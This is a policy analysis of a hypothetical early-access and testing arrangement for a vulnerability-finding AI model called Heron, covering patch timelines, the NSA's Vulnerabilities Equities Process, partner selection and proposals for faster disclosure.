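A patch protects only the people who install it. Verizon found that companies took a median of 43 days to fully patch a known exploited flaw, which we can use to roughly estimate how many systems would still be exposed. If half of companies have installed a patch after 43 days, and the same fraction of the rest install it each day, the share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/43). This is probably optimistic, because Verizon also found that only 26% of such flaws were ever fully fixed.

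The table applies this to six invented flaws in software that Heron could attack. It assumes that the browser updates itself.

| Software with the flaw | Patch available | Situation on 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 17 April | Most users are safe |
| Encryption library | 30 April | 82% of companies are exposed |
| Remote-access device | 10 May | 97% of companies are exposed |
| Water pump controller | 8 August | Everyone is exposed |
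| Abandoned file library | Never | Everyone is exposed, and CERT/CC will publish the flaw on 25 May |
| Records program for small hospitals | Never | Everyone is exposed, because no partner scanned it |

Delaying Heron's release would help more with the pump controller's flaw than with the encryption library's. The pump controller's flaw is still secret, and Heron could find it for anyone who asked. Once the encryption library's patch is public, attackers can use other models to study it, so releasing Heron adds less danger. A developer deciding when to release should therefore care more about whether patches exist than about whether everyone has installed them.

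Waiting for installation would also take much longer, since by the same formula 90% of companies would have installed the encryption library's patch only after 143 days, on 20 September. If a rival had released an equally capable closed model in March, the British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag implies that an open-weight equivalent would appear between July and October, and holding Heron back might then protect nobody.

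The government's 30 days of access also delay repair, because the partners start scanning only afterwards. If the partners had received Heron on 1 March, when the government did, every patch in the table could have arrived 30 days earlier. The share of companies exposed through the encryption library on 12 May would then have been 51% instead of 82%. The order allows access for "up to" 30 days, so the developer and officials could agree on a shorter period without changing the order. The government's testers could also report flaws they find in ordinary software during the 30 days, but section 3(b) does not call for this.

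Attackers will ignore most of the flaws. Google's researchers found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave a historical figure of 5% or 6% in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). If the partners reported 200 flaws, attackers would probably use none or one of them at the lower rate, and about ten at the higher rate. New flaws have had less time to attract attackers, which may explain part of the gap.

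It is also unclear whether attackers prefer flaws found by AI. In the first half of 2026, these were no more or less likely to be exploited than other flaws, according to the security firm VulnCheck, cited in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. But Google's researchers found that half of the AI-found flaws they identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. One was in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. By the formula above, about 94% of companies would still have been exposed on the fourth day.

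Companies install patches slowly partly because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. Daniel said most businesses used to test patches exhaustively because they would accept no risk of breakage. He now sees a trade-off between, for example, a 1% chance of breaking something and an attack costing $50 million. If the breakage would cost $1 million, installing the patch untested has an expected cost of $10,000. Installing it is worthwhile if doing so lowers the chance of the attack by more than 0.02 percentage points. A hospital might reasonably decide differently, since a broken system could interrupt treatment.

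The closest precedent, Project Glasswing, is discouraging, though the evidence is thin. Fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were fully patched, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026). This opinion piece by someone at the security firm Xint was published in June, about two months after the project began. It gives no source or date for the figure, which may describe the project's first weeks.

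### Flaws that the NSA might keep

Suppose that on 8 March an NSA tester uses Heron to find an unknown flaw in a router. American internet providers use the router, and so does a foreign ministry that the agency spies on. Telling the maker would protect the providers but would also close a way into the ministry.

The NSA's defensive and offensive work overlaps in the same offices. Its AI Security Center, which helps American developers protect their models, also supplies most of the technical expertise for the task force bringing commercial models onto secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads that task force, according to The Decoder. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said AI tools were becoming essential to both offensive and defensive operations.

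The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw like the one in the router. "Equities" are different agencies' interests in a flaw. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers a flaw not yet publicly known submits it and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA, have five working days to declare an interest. They consider how widely Americans use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying. If they cannot agree, an interagency board decides. The NSA provides the secretariat.

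The board normally meets once a month but can meet sooner. If it decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. The router's maker could therefore learn of a disputed flaw found on 8 March after the partners had received Heron. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has decided not to disclose.

Whether the VEP covers a flaw found with a model depends on who finds it and whom they tell:

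- **The NSA finds it during a test.** The flaw should go through the VEP, because the charter has no exception for flaws found with AI.
- **A partner or developer finds it and tells the maker directly.** The VEP does not apply, because the government has nothing to decide.
- **A partner reports it to CISA for coordinated disclosure.** CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* exempts the report from the VEP, so the board cannot decide to keep the flaw secret.
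- **A partner reports it to Gold Eagle, but it does not become a CISA case.** No published rule covers this.
- **A developer gives it to the NSA under a nondisclosure agreement.** The flaw may escape the VEP, because the charter allows exceptions for agreements with outside partners.

The exemption for CISA's reports prevents the VEP from delaying disclosure, but it does not stop an intelligence agency that sees a report from using the flaw before the patch arrives. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, helps manage Gold Eagle, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Officials have not said whether the NSA's offensive staff can read the reports.

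In 2017, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the exception for nondisclosure agreements "problematic" because such agreements were reportedly very common, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. The exception matters more under the June order, which requires suitable nondisclosure terms whenever a developer gives the government a covered model. Those terms are meant to protect the developer's secrets, but if a developer also handed over a list of flaws the model had found, the NSA could argue that the agreement kept those flaws out of the VEP. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

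*After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to how the government keeps flaws for offensive use. One reason to agree is that such flaws now stay secret for less time. Anthropic says that different finders are increasingly discovering the same flaws. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that two members of an OpenAI-led defence consortium independently found the PHP vulnerability in October.

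If there is a 2% chance each month that somebody else finds the router flaw, it has a 78% chance of staying secret for a year. If better models raise the monthly chance to 15%, the chance of it staying secret falls to 14%. A yearly review would then be much too slow, and the case for telling the maker at once would be stronger.

### Passing secret findings to defenders

The order lets officials share assessments with AI developers and researchers, but it does not mention the companies that run power stations or water systems. A water company could therefore become a trusted partner and receive Heron without learning the classified test results. If Heron had proved unusually good at attacking pump controllers, the company might not know to check them and might spend its ten days scanning its billing system instead.

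The recent warning about encryption shows that secret findings can reach ordinary defenders, though sometimes slowly. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private discussions had been under way since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

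The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, and then gave companies specific guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic later said that the weaknesses did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Operators can therefore start moving to those standards without knowing the details of the weaknesses.

Codebreakers would value such weaknesses, so the warning is good evidence that the NSA will sometimes put defence first. However, outsiders cannot judge whether the months of secrecy were necessary. Replacing encryption across a large company takes a long time, and an earlier warning would have let operators start sooner.

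### Who gets early access

If the 40 partners are mostly big banks and technology companies, they will mostly scan the software they use themselves. The small hospitals in the example will eventually get the patches for the encryption library, but nobody will have looked for flaws in the records program that only they use.

It would be better to give the company that makes the records program early access to Heron, so that it could find the flaw once and fix it for all its customers. Giving Heron to every small hospital would not solve the problem, because few have staff who could run a scan or repair what it found. Officials could choose partners by listing the software that essential services depend on and checking that someone is scanning each program. Giving access to software suppliers would also make favouritism harder, since a bank would gain little commercial advantage from its supplier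 having the model.

Allied governments have a similar problem. A British hospital can install a public patch for the encryption library, but British officials cannot scan the health service's own software without access to the model. When Axios asked in August about the early-access arrangements, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

Companies can still make their own agreements with allies. Microsoft signed a testing agreement with the British institute in May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. But in September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, which suggests that such agreements may not guarantee timely access.

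One reason to keep the group small is that each extra partner is another place where someone could misuse an account or leak a flaw. Another is that allied intelligence agencies might want to keep the flaws they find secret instead of reporting them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. An agreement to share models would therefore need to require every government to report flaws in common software to the maker.

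### Ways to repair the sequence

The government could address the NSA's conflict of interest by putting a separate body in charge of repair. Testers would have to send every flaw in commercial software to CISA within, say, two days, and CISA would tell the maker unless the president's advisers agreed in writing to an exception. In the example, the router's maker would learn of the flaw by about 10 March instead of waiting for the board.

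The NSA could evade the rule by leaving the router out of the official test, then searching it with its own copy of Heron after the release. The VEP would still apply to whatever it found, but the two-day deadline would not. The rule would also give CISA, already short of staff, more work. A separate repair body would certainly depend on the NSA to explain some of its findings. VandeHei goes further and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to test the best models by attacking systems with them, which is too strong a claim given CAISI's 40 evaluations. The rule would still be worth having, because it would stop a voluntary safety test from becoming a source of new flaws for offensive use.

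Unclassified summaries would help the water company. After testing Heron, the NSA could tell operators that the model can get from one employee's password to control of an office network within a day, and list the settings that slow it down. The NSA would not need to reveal the test tasks or name an unpatched product.

Even a vague warning can help attackers, though. The PHP developers gave 18 hours' notice of their patch so that defenders could prepare. During that time, someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and others used it to work out an exploit. A security company then published its version of the fix six hours early. The safest summaries would therefore describe general abilities and defences, and leave out specific flaws until a patch or another protection was ready.

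A developer could also tie the public release to patching. For Heron, it might promise to wait until 90% of the serious flaws reported by 10 April had patches or until 9 June, whichever came first. The June deadline would prevent one slow maker from blocking the release, and the April cutoff would keep new discoveries from extending the wait. The developer would have to offer this condition itself, because officials could not impose it under section 3 without creating the kind of mandatory clearance that section 3(c) disclaims.

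Such a promise would give the developer an incentive to find fewer flaws. If the partners scanned carelessly and reported only ten flaws, makers might patch nine within a week, and Heron could go on sale in April with hundreds still undiscovered. The developer and the partners would need to agree beforehand on which programs to scan and how much computing power to use on each. They could also send a proposed patch with every report, as Anthropic tries to do, so that the maintainers would have less to write.
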